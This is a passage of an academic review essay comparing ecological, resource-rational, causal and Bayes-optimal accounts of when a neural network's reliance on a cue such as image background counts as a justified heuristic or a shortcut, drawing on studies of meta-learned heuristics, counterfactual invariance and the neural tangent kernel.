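Ishita Dasgupta, who co-wrote the article, had earlier worked with other colleagues to train a network to answer questions about probability as closely as possible, on average, to Bayes' rule. They limited its hidden units, the units between input and output that do the intermediate processing. The network had too few of these units to match the rule closely on every question, so it learned which sources of information it could usually ignore, and it reproduced human errors in probabilistic reasoning. A network like this could learn to neglect the proportion of engineers in a group, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did, if such proportions had seldom mattered in its training.

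Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, limited the information in a network's weights instead. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another and keeps a running memory of them, to predict which of two options was better from four numerical cues. Each task lasted ten rounds, with feedback after each, and the importance of the cues changed from task to task. Training minimised

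prediction loss + β × KL[*q*(Θ) ‖ *p*(Θ)].

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution *q* over the network's weights Θ departs from a prior *p*. One can interpret it as the number of bits needed to describe the network to someone who knows only the prior. β sets the penalty per bit. The prior favours weights of zero, so when β is high, only the most useful connections remain.

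Binz and colleagues did this in three environments. When the cues always arrived in order of importance, the network learned to rely on the top one. This is take-the-best without the search through further cues, because two options almost always differ on a numerical cue. When the direction of every cue was known, the network weighted them all equally, as tallying does. Without information about either order or direction, it learned weighted combinations of several cues.

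They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For *d* cues with weights *w*, taken without their signs, it is

*G* = ΣΣ|*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*| ÷ (2*d* Σ*wᵢ*),

where the double sum runs over all pairs of cues. Equal weights give 0, and with four cues a single non-zero weight gives 0.75, the maximum. The penalised network's coefficients stayed close to the maximum when it knew the ranking and close to zero when it knew the directions. A network with no penalty tended towards the same heuristics only in the first few rounds, when it had little data, and many of its later decisions combined several cues.

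This comparison separates two explanations of heuristics. Both networks had adapted to the same environments, so fit to the environment explains the temporary tendency, as expected given that simple rules have an advantage in small samples. The lasting preference required a penalty on complexity. Binz and colleagues then gave people similar tasks, presented as sports contests between aliens, and report that the vast majority used each heuristic in the conditions where the model predicted it.

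Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, applied a similar penalty to a system made of two recurrent networks. Dual-process theories divide the mind into a fast, habitual part and a slower, deliberate part. The minimum description length principle is a rule for choosing among models of some data. It favours the model *M* that minimises *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*), the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data *D*. Moskovitz and colleagues trained their system to maximise

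E[*R*] − λ[*L*(π₀) + *L*(π|π₀)],

where *R* is the total reward and λ now sets the price of a bit. π₀ is the behaviour of a default network, which has to be simple, and π is the behaviour of a control network, which can override the default but pays for disagreeing with it.

In a navigation task with two possible goals, one of them more common in training, the complete system went to whichever goal the researchers signalled. When they removed the control network, the system always went to the common goal, because the default network had learned to ignore the signal. In the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, the default network read the word, and the control network had to override it.

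The system also learned the single-cue rule on Binz and colleagues' task. When Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the penalty for disagreement, it began to use several cues in its answers. Its default network still kept the single-cue rule, so a system can contain a heuristic that no longer appears in its answers.

This work has two limitations. Moskovitz and colleagues built the system with two networks, so the result describes what each network learned but doesn't explain why a mind would divide in the first place. Also, on a standard test of habit against planning, the system divided into a habitual default network and a planning control network only under "certain carefully-chosen parameterizations". Other settings produced mixtures of habit and planning. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that people and animals produce mixtures too, but a model that can produce either a clear division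 or a mixture is harder to test.

These studies all restricted what the network could store or represent. In a preprint, *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) let a recurrent network control how long it computed before choosing. Besides ordinary actions, such as choosing a snack, the network could take "mental actions", each of which returned a noisy estimate of one snack's value and carried a small penalty. They trained it to maximise reward minus these penalties, as in a metalevel decision process, but did not specify how it should represent its beliefs.

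The network learned to examine snacks whose value it was unsure of and, when there were three, to neglect the one that looked worst. People's eye movements follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues could read both the estimated values and their precision from the network's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. On harder planning tasks, the network learned something like best-first search, which always explores the most promising option found so far. A network can thus learn which computations are worth doing, at least when someone has set the penalty for computing in advance.

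### Costs invented after the fact

Anyone can defend a mistake by claiming that avoiding it would have taken too much computation. To defend the 85% background rule, one only has to assert that the computation needed to read the shape carries a penalty of 0.06 of a correct answer. Inferring that penalty from the network's behaviour would be circular, since its reliance on background implies a high penalty only if we already assume that it uses computation efficiently.

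Lieder and Griffiths' fifth step is open to this objection because it allows researchers to revise the assumed constraints when a prediction fails. But they also say that researchers can stop revising once they have made reasonable attempts to model the constraints from the available evidence, even if people still depart from the model. They describe resource rationality as "a methodological device" for turning assumptions into models, not as a new standard for assessing human judgements. Elsewhere in the same article, though, they call bounded optimality a realistic normative standard. If resource rationality is only a device, a model that fits a bias explains the bias without showing that it is justified.

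The best protection against inventing a penalty for computation is to keep the penalty fixed, change something else and predict what will happen. If the penalty for reading the shape really is 0.06, then doubling the reward for a correct answer makes the shape worth 0.10, and a network retrained under the new rewards should switch to it. The finding that people abandon probability matching when the stakes rise is evidence of this kind. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a computer also used the theory to derive a heuristic for choosing between bets that nobody had proposed. Someone using it checks only what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and takes the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people used this heuristic in the kind of problem for which it is optimal.

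Binz and colleagues' simulations also pass this test, because β was the same in all three environments and only the information about the cues changed. Their comparisons with individual people are weaker evidence, because there they fitted β to the data. An earlier paper, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019), shows the difficulty with fitting a penalty to people's choices. Binz and Endres trained networks under six strengths of penalty to choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, and compared them with 44 people. For 42 of the 44, this family of networks explained the choices much better than a rule that always takes the option with the higher estimated value. But the best-matching penalty varied between people, and one of the intermediate strengths was the best match for nobody, although the next weaker one was best for 20 people and the next stronger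 for nine. This gap would be surprising if the penalty measured a real limit that varies from person to person, and Binz and Endres do not explain it.

### What a network pays for

A more basic problem for neural networks is that a standard image classifier does the same computation on every photograph, whichever cue determines its answer. Two networks of the same design take the same time and use essentially the same energy per photograph, even if one follows background and the other follows shape. If *k* is the extra computation needed to look at the shape, it is zero, and the 85% rule is simply a fault. To defend the rule as a way of saving resources, one would have to show that it shortens the network's description or reduces the capacity, training or generated reasoning steps the network needs to answer.

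Of these, description length has been measured best. Binz and colleagues and Moskovitz and colleagues both calculated it during training, and Binz and colleagues interpret it as the storage the algorithm needs. However, the number of bits depends on the researchers' choice of prior. Under a prior that favoured equal weights over zeros, tallying would take few bits and single-cue rules would take many. In both studies the researchers also added the penalty on description length themselves, so the results show how networks behave under such a penalty but not that ordinary networks face one. The penalty may even help. Moskovitz and colleagues found that their system learned new tasks faster than one without it, which suggests that simple rules were useful there because they generalised, as in the argument for ignoring information when samples are small.

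Capacity is easier to measure, since one can count hidden units, as Dasgupta and colleagues did. It is also a fixed limit, so nobody needs to decide how to weigh extra units against accuracy. If a network is too small to recognise shapes, it couldn't have used the shape rule. This would defend a very small network's use of a heuristic, but it would be hard to believe that a large image classifier is too small to recognise shapes when it already distinguishes hundreds of kinds of animal.

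None of these studies included training in the resources a network uses. Moskovitz and colleagues counted how many attempts their system needed to find the shortest path to a new goal, but they used the count to measure success. One could similarly count how many photographs a network needs before it can use shape, and how many before it can use background. The difference would be a cost to whoever collects the photographs and pays for the computing.

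Generated reasoning steps fit Lieder and Griffiths' formula most closely, because the system uses computation on them at each decision. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses more time and electricity for every extra step, and researchers can count the steps. Chen and colleagues counted their network's mental actions, but they chose the penalty for each one, and a separate module supplied the information. They did not measure the resources a network uses to work something out itself.

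Even an accurate measurement would not settle how many extra bits a correct answer is worth. Suppose the smallest network that follows shape takes a thousand more bits to describe than the smallest that follows background. The owner pays for that storage once, however many photographs the network classifies. Over a million photographs in the variant, the shape rule would get 50,000 more right, so the extra storage per photograph would be tiny and the background rule would be very hard to justify. Over ten photographs on a device with almost no memory, the background rule might be the sensible choice. The exchange rate between bits and errors appears in the formulas as λ or β, and for an image classifier it depends on the people who pay for the storage and suffer from the mistakes.

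## The view that a shortcut departs from the intended or causal solution

Ecological rationality and resource rationality both allow the background rule under some conditions, such as when few photographs come from the zoo or when reading the shape takes too much computation. Many machine-learning researchers would still call the rule a shortcut, because they wanted the network to recognise animals and it recognises scenery instead. On this view, a shortcut is a rule that departs from the solution its designers intended, even if it is very accurate. This definition is only useful if other people can work out what the designers intended. The main proposal for making it precise uses causation instead of intention: a good rule responds only to things that affect the right answer.

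### Four levels of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four levels, each contained in the one before. The first level contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, including those that overfit. The third contains the rules that also pass the usual test on new examples from the same source, and these include shortcuts. The fourth is the intended solution, which, unlike a shortcut, keeps working when the new examples differ systematically from the training data.

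Their pictures of stars and moons illustrate all four. The network they trained learned to tell the objects apart by location. It would also have passed the usual test by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The table shows how these three rules and two worse ones perform when a tester changes the pictures.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Locations shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
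|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise the training pictures | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Location | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Number of white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Each of the two shortcuts still works on the test where the other fails. A researcher who only shuffled the locations would conclude that counting white pixels was as good as recognising shapes. Success under one distribution shift therefore shows only that a network doesn't depend on the cues the testers thought to change.

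The training data do not single out one rule either, since all three rules fit every training picture. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because cows tend to stand on grass. Which of the fitting rules a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias. For example, a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the location rule.

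Animals also find unintended solutions. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint. Their method solved the maze and was a problem only for the experimenters, who wanted to study sight.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also think that solution is mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems, which is why engineers use machine learning. If engineers could write down exactly how to recognise a cow, they wouldn't need thousands of examples. The aim isn't always to copy the human rule either, since doctors may want a network that does better than they do.

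*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines shortcuts in terms of what a task is intended to measure. For each task, someone specifies which input features are relevant. Any correlation between another input feature and the answer is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a correlation. In the survey's example, a model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background is irrelevant because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. But if the designers wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be the spurious cue. The definition is clear once someone has listed the relevant features, but it gives no method for listing them.

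### Treating every single cue as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a definition for language tasks that doesn't require such a list. They assume that in a language-understanding task, no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label by itself. For a label *y* with two possible values and features *xᵢ*, this means

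*p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every *i*.

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In such a task, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically.

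Real datasets depart from this condition because the people who create them have habits and preferences. Gardner and colleagues model this as a person who draws examples from a balanced source but rejects a share *r* of those that pair "amazing" with a negative label. For each positive example with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the proportion of positive examples becomes 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.2, that is about 56%. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, but it does make the departure easier to detect. The test statistic is

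*z* = (*p̂* − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed proportion and *n* is the number of times the word occurs. At 56%, *z* is about 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, and about 11 after 10,000, which could not.

Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many individual words were correlated with one of the three answers, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". The correlations also affected a model trained on SNLI. Given a single word, the model assigned the associated answer a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

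They concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, and object to it only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The definition therefore still depends on an intention, although a single intention now covers all language tasks. The definition doesn't apply well to photographs. In the cow-and-camel example, an animal's shape points to the right answer 90% of the time, so shape would be a spurious cue, just as background is.

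### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

A causal definition looks at what happens when someone changes a cue. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the informal idea that a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. Engineers look for such dependence with stress tests. They might change the gender of a sentence's subject, for example, and see whether a model changes its judgement of the sentence's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues turn this into a definition. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to an aspect *Z* of the input if

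*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, where *X*(*z*) is the input as it would have been if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A model predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes written at several hospitals. Some hospitals see more cases of the disease, and each has its own way of formatting notes, so the formatting helps to predict the diagnosis at these hospitals but not at a new one, where accuracy falls. Here *Z* is the hospital, and *X*(*z*) is the note that hospital *z* would have produced for a patient with the same diagnosis. An invariant model would give the same prediction for every version of the note.

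Nobody can observe the same patient's notes from every hospital, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of invariance that researchers can check in ordinary data. Which one to check depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the input, as a diagnosis shapes the notes, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If the input causes the label, as when people read a text and then rate it, and *Z* is correlated with the label only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of *Z* overall. A model can pass the right check without being invariant.

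### Pizza, sushi and negation

Gardner and colleagues' criterion concerns correlation, while counterfactual invariance concerns the effects of a change. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a cue can meet either condition without the other. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, for building restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Each review has a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective, and only the last two determine whether it is positive.

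In the first case, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4. The probability that a pizza review is positive is then (1 + α)/2, so if α is 0.6, "pizza" predicts a positive review 80% of the time. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label of any sentence the grammar can produce. For example, "the pizza was delicious" and "the sushi was delicious" are both positive. Among people who prefer sushi, α might be −0.6, and a model that had learned to predict a positive review from "pizza" would be right only 20% of the time.

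The second case involves negation. A positive review can read "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one can read "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Let β₊ be the probability that a positive review uses the form without negation, and β₋ the same probability for a negative review. If both are one half, the four phrases are equally common. Half the reviews containing "delicious" are then positive, as are half of those containing "wasn't", so neither word predicts the label by itself, even though changing either one reverses the meaning of the review.

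The balance fails if, say, both probabilities are 0.9 because people find "was delicious" more natural than "wasn't disappointing". Then 90% of reviews containing "delicious" are positive. Under Gardner and colleagues' condition, this correlation would be spurious, even though no reviewer has shown any bias and the adjective does affect the meaning. In a larger grammar, more probabilities would have to balance. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in real language is correlated with the label, so correlation alone cannot identify the cues that will cause problems.

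He argues that "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness" is possible without domain knowledge, or knowledge of the subject the data describe. In the toy grammar, one has to know that the name of a dish doesn't determine what a reviewer thought of it, and this can't be learned from the frequencies alone. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with the fact that European countries with more storks have more births. Storks could bring babies, babies could attract storks, or economic development could affect both. Without further assumptions, data on storks and births alone can't distinguish these explanations, because each could produce the same frequencies.

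The necessary knowledge can be partial. Eisenstein points out that the sentiment of a film review should not change with the actors' names, even though some names are correlated with good reviews. Knowing this is enough to design a stress test without a causal model of all of English.

However, a rule can use a causally relevant cue and still be a bad rule. Models trained on sentence pairs often treat negation as a sign that the sentences contradict each other. Since adding "not" can create a contradiction, the causal criterion gives no reason to avoid this cue. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither criterion separates the negation from the adjective in his own grammar. Image networks similarly classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real property of an animal, but the network classifies by texture alone. A causal test of single cues would miss both shortcuts,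 so one also has to test how the rule combines its cues.

### The verdict on the background rule

The network changes its answer whenever someone repaints the grass behind a cow as sand, even though the animal is still a cow. The network is therefore not counterfactually invariant to the background, and its rule is a shortcut. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the rule is right on 95% or 85% of ordinary photographs, or on how many photographs come from the zoo. A farmer and a zookeeper with identical copies of the network would reach the same conclusion, provided that both wanted to know which animal was in the picture.

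Shape also seems to fail this test. If someone edits the photograph to give the cow a hump, the animal photographed is still a cow, because the animal causes the shape in the picture and not the other way round. Eisenstein suggests that when the label causes the input, one should change the label and see which features change. If a camel replaces the cow on the same patch of grass, the shape changes and the background doesn't, which separates the two cues as intended. But this works only because the analyst chose to keep the grass fixed. If the animal had been a camel from birth, the background would probably have changed too, from grass to sand. Two people therefore have to agree on what stays fixed to be sure of reaching the same verdict.

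Counterfactual invariance is also so strict that even the best possible use of the two cues violates it if *f* is the predicted probability. In the variant, where background is right 85% of the time, the Bayes-optimal classifier follows the shape whenever the cues disagree, so repainting the background never changes its answer, but it does change its confidence. When both cues point to "cow", the probability of a cow is 76.5/(76.5 + 1.5), or about 98%. After someone repaints the background, the classifier would put it at 13.5/(13.5 + 8.5), or about 61%.

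### Reliable cues that cause nothing

Many useful heuristics rely on cues that have no effect on the answer. Someone indoors can tell that it is raining by looking for open umbrellas, although closing the umbrellas would not stop the rain. Take-the-best judges a German city's size partly by whether it has a soccer team in the top league, although promoting a team doesn't increase the city's population. Both rules can be defended if the test is instead whether the answer affects the cue, since rain causes people to open umbrellas and a large population probably helps a team. A barometer fails both tests. Moving its needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, and the storm doesn't move the needle, because a fall in air pressure precedes both. Yet a sailor could rely on a barometer for a lifetime. If every rule based on a non-causal cue is a shortcut, then some shortcuts never fail in practice, which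 conflicts with the working definition of a shortcut as a rule that fails when the data change.

Counterfactual invariance has the same consequence. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant model in one setting is also the most accurate invariant model in other settings with the same causal structure. The guarantee applies only to comparisons between invariant models. They also show that an invariant model leaves out the information in *Z* even when that information would be useful in every setting.

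Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested how much this matters using real data for 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains. For each one, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome, trained models on either those features or all of them, and tested the models in domains they had not seen. On every task, the models that used all features were more accurate in both the old and the new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain. Methods designed to learn causal relations did no better, and the results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for misclassified features.

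*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the non-causal features in these tasks were stable across domains, so models benefited from using them. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal changed their relation to the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation didn't hold in these tasks, not that the theory is wrong when they do. This reply successfully defends the theory but makes it less useful to an engineer, because knowing which features are causal doesn't tell the engineer which will fail if causal features can change their relation to the outcome while non-causal ones stay stable.

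The theory predicts good performance in the worst case, but most tests measure less extreme cases. In the cow-and-camel example, the shape rule is the safer choice for the worst case, but the background rule is more accurate as long as zoo photographs are rare. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar contrast in hospital data. Its model uses only causal variables, which in theory gives the best worst-case performance under the assumed shifts. But when its developers trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones, a version that also used the non-causal variables performed even better.

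The evidence for images is more favourable to the causal view. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, argue that a feature can be stable across settings without being causally effective. They evaluate whether features are necessary and sufficient for the prediction, and report consistent accuracy gains when the type of image changes. Nastl and Hardt's tables of named variables may therefore be a poor guide to photographs, where backgrounds can change more easily.

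### Why non-causal cues might fail more often

Defenders of the causal view can accept that some non-causal cues are reliable and argue that such cues are less likely to survive a change of setting. Schölkopf and colleagues base this argument on the way a causal model divides a distribution into separate mechanisms:

*P*(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) = ∏ *P*(*Xᵢ* | *PAᵢ*),

where *PAᵢ* stands for the direct causes of *Xᵢ*. Their example is the altitude and temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high and low stations, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. Only the first factor in *P*(altitude) × *P*(temperature | altitude) changes much at the border. Someone who instead predicted altitude from temperature would find that the relation itself had changed.

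They generalise this as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, according to which small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of its causal mechanisms. In the cow-and-camel example, the causal factors are the frequency of each animal, the background given the animal and the shape given the animal. Moving from the meadow to the zoo changes only how the background depends on the animal, which fits the hypothesis well. But a network has to infer the animal from the photograph, and that relation changes a lot. When the background and shape both point to "cow", the probability of a cow falls from over 99% in the meadow to 50% in the zoo.

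Eisenstein uses the hypothesis to connect the causal meaning of "spurious" with the practical one. How often people use a phrase varies from place to place, but the meanings of words are generally stable. For example, some reviewers could easily prefer sushi, but it is much harder to imagine a population that uses "delicious" to express disgust.

Suppose that each mechanism has a 10% chance of changing in a new setting, independently of the others. An association that depends on one mechanism then holds in 90% of new settings, and one that depends on three holds in 0.9³, or about 73%. Although the second is less reliable, an engineer might reasonably use it if it adds enough accuracy and its failure would do little harm.

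Some mechanisms may also be more likely to change than others, and the hypothesis does not specify which ones will change. Fog or an unusual camera angle would alter the relation between an animal and its visible shape but leave the grass green, so the core feature would fail while the background remained reliable. Knowing what is likely to vary again requires domain knowledge.

Researchers still assume sparse shifts more often than they demonstrate them. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds the hypothesis into a prior that favours changes in only a few mechanisms. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each mechanism differs between fewer than half of all pairs of settings. It also distinguishes these underlying shifts from observed shifts, because hidden common causes and selective sampling can make additional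 relations appear to shift.

Neural networks pose a further problem because the hypothesis applies to causal variables, such as the animal and the place, while the network receives pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues regard discovering such variables from raw data as a central unsolved problem. If researchers already have the variables and data from several settings, sparse shifts can help them find the causal structure. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) presents a method that favours the causal graph in which the fewest mechanisms change between settings. To use it, a researcher would need photographs from both the meadow and the zoo, because the meadow photographs alone would provide no shift to compare.

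## The view that a shortcut is reliance beyond what the evidence warrants

A sailor can reasonably rely on a barometer even though barometers don't cause storms. The mistake would be to trust it more than its record justifies, for example by ignoring a better sign of bad weather. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to neural networks by defining shortcut bias as a model's reliance on a cue minus the reliance of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Under this definition, using a cue the designers didn't intend is a fault only to the extent that the model relies on it more than the optimal classifier does.

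### Measuring the excess

To calculate the optimal classifier, Hermann and colleagues generated their own data. Each case belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1, and has two hidden numbers, *s* for the potential shortcut and *c* for the core feature. Within each class, both numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Their means are positive for one class and negative for the other, so the sign of each number is a clue to the class. A feature's predictivity is the probability that this clue is right, for example

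ρ = P(*y* = sign(*s*)).

The network receives the hidden numbers *s* and *c* only through 100 input values, in which each number appears along its own random direction, multiplied by an amplification factor. Amplifying a feature makes it more available, meaning easier for the network to extract and use, without changing how well it predicts the class. Hermann and colleagues also made features less available by passing them through extra nonlinear layers before the network received them. They could therefore vary predictivity and availability separately.

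After training, they gave the network 900 test cases spread evenly over the possible values of *s* and *c*, and calculated

reliance = E[*ŷ*(sign(*s*) − sign(*c*))],

where *ŷ* is the network's answer. When the two signs agree, the bracket is zero, so only conflicts count. With answers coded as +1 and −1, a model that always follows the shortcut scores +1 and one that always follows the core feature scores −1. Hermann and colleagues don't state their coding, but this one gives the range they report, and coding the answers as 1 and 0 would only halve every score. The shortcut bias is then

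bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

The optimal classifier usually gives the shortcut some weight. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.90 and the two hidden numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. A network that used the same weights would have no shortcut bias.

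### The excess in the cow-and-camel example

A cue's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. Because cows and camels are equally common in the example and the two cues err independently within each class, the optimal classifier adds the log-odds of the cues that point to "cow", subtracts those of the cues that point to "camel", and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

In the original example, the background has log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and shape has log-odds of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. When the cues conflict, the background outweighs shape by about 0.75, so the optimal classifier follows the background. Its reliance on the background is +1, the same as the network's, so the excess is zero. In the variant, the background's log-odds are only ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Shape now outweighs the background, so the optimal classifier's reliance on the background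 is −1. The network's reliance is still +1, so its excess is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest value the formula allows.

The background rule is thus a legitimate heuristic in the original example and a shortcut in the variant. The designers' wish to recognise animals makes no difference on this view, though it does on the causal view. Hermann and colleagues use "shortcut" for the more available but less predictive feature, so by their definition the background couldn't be the shortcut in the original example, where it is the more predictive feature.

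The score also combines two faults, overusing the background and neglecting the shape. In the variant, the best prediction still gives the background a weight of 1.73. A network that followed only the background and was 85% confident in every answer would give it that same weight. Its mistake would be to give shape a weight of zero instead of 2.20. The formula doesn't separate the two faults because it subtracts the network's agreement with one cue from its agreement with the other.

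### Why networks rely too much on available cues

When Hermann and colleagues made the two features equally predictive, their networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

The bias also depended on the network's design. Hermann and colleagues took a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, amplified it to 64 times the strength of the core feature, and found that deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, showed relatively little bias. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

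They then tested availability in images containing a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, relied more on the larger object. When the shortcut object was four times the size of the other, the network relied on it too much even if its colour was less predictive. This may explain why networks often use backgrounds, which tend to cover more of a photograph than the animal does.

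Hermann and colleagues found similar results with more realistic images from Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, the network made many more mistakes on images where bird and background conflicted, while the optimal classifier changed far less. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network more accurate on these images. These changes didn't alter how well the background predicted the bird, so predictivity alone can't explain the network's reliance on the background.

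These experiments are several years old and used small networks, so the amounts of bias they found may not apply to current systems. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found excess reliance in an even clearer case. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, they studied tasks where the stable feature completely determines the label in the training data, so the shortcut adds no information. Models trained in the standard way still used the shortcut. In the cow-and-camel example, this would be like a network using the background even though shape always identified the animal correctly.

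### The kernel theory

Hermann and colleagues explain the effect of availability with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In a wide enough network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can use it to calculate what the network will learn.

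For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), they derived that the output is more sensitive to whichever of two features has the larger *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class means from zero. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the output is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. They found no such preference for the more available feature in a linear network.

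The proof uses an approximate kernel and assumes that cases of the same class vary little. The difference between the two sensitivities appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the preference but not a practical estimate of its size. The theorem also measures sensitivity without subtracting that of an optimal classifier.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, don't assume that the variation within groups is small. They define a network's features as the eigenfunctions of its kernel, which are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that determines its speed of learning. After training time *t*, the share of a pattern still to be learned is

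e^(−ηλ*t*),

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its remaining error halves ten times in the time the other's halves once.

Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on data that form clusters, most of which carry the shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds in their training set were in front of water. They proved that patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training. In a simple case where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the size of a pattern's final weight is

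*w* = π*m* ÷ (*v* + π*m*²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from the origin and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters each contain 45% of the data and two others each contain 5%, with *m* and *v* both equal to 1. The large clusters then get weights of 0.31 and the small ones about 0.05. If the variance were zero, all four weights would be 1. Hermann and colleagues' assumption of small variance therefore removes an effect that can produce shortcuts even in linear networks.

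However, these weights belong to the linear function that best fits the training distribution. Lim and colleagues don't subtract the reliance that an optimal classifier would place on the shortcut, so the data may justify some of the influence they attribute to shortcuts. They extended the results to ReLU networks and ResNet-18 only by experiment. On real images, they found that shortcuts predicted the labels less well than core features but were more closely aligned with the leading eigenfunctions. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' account of availability.

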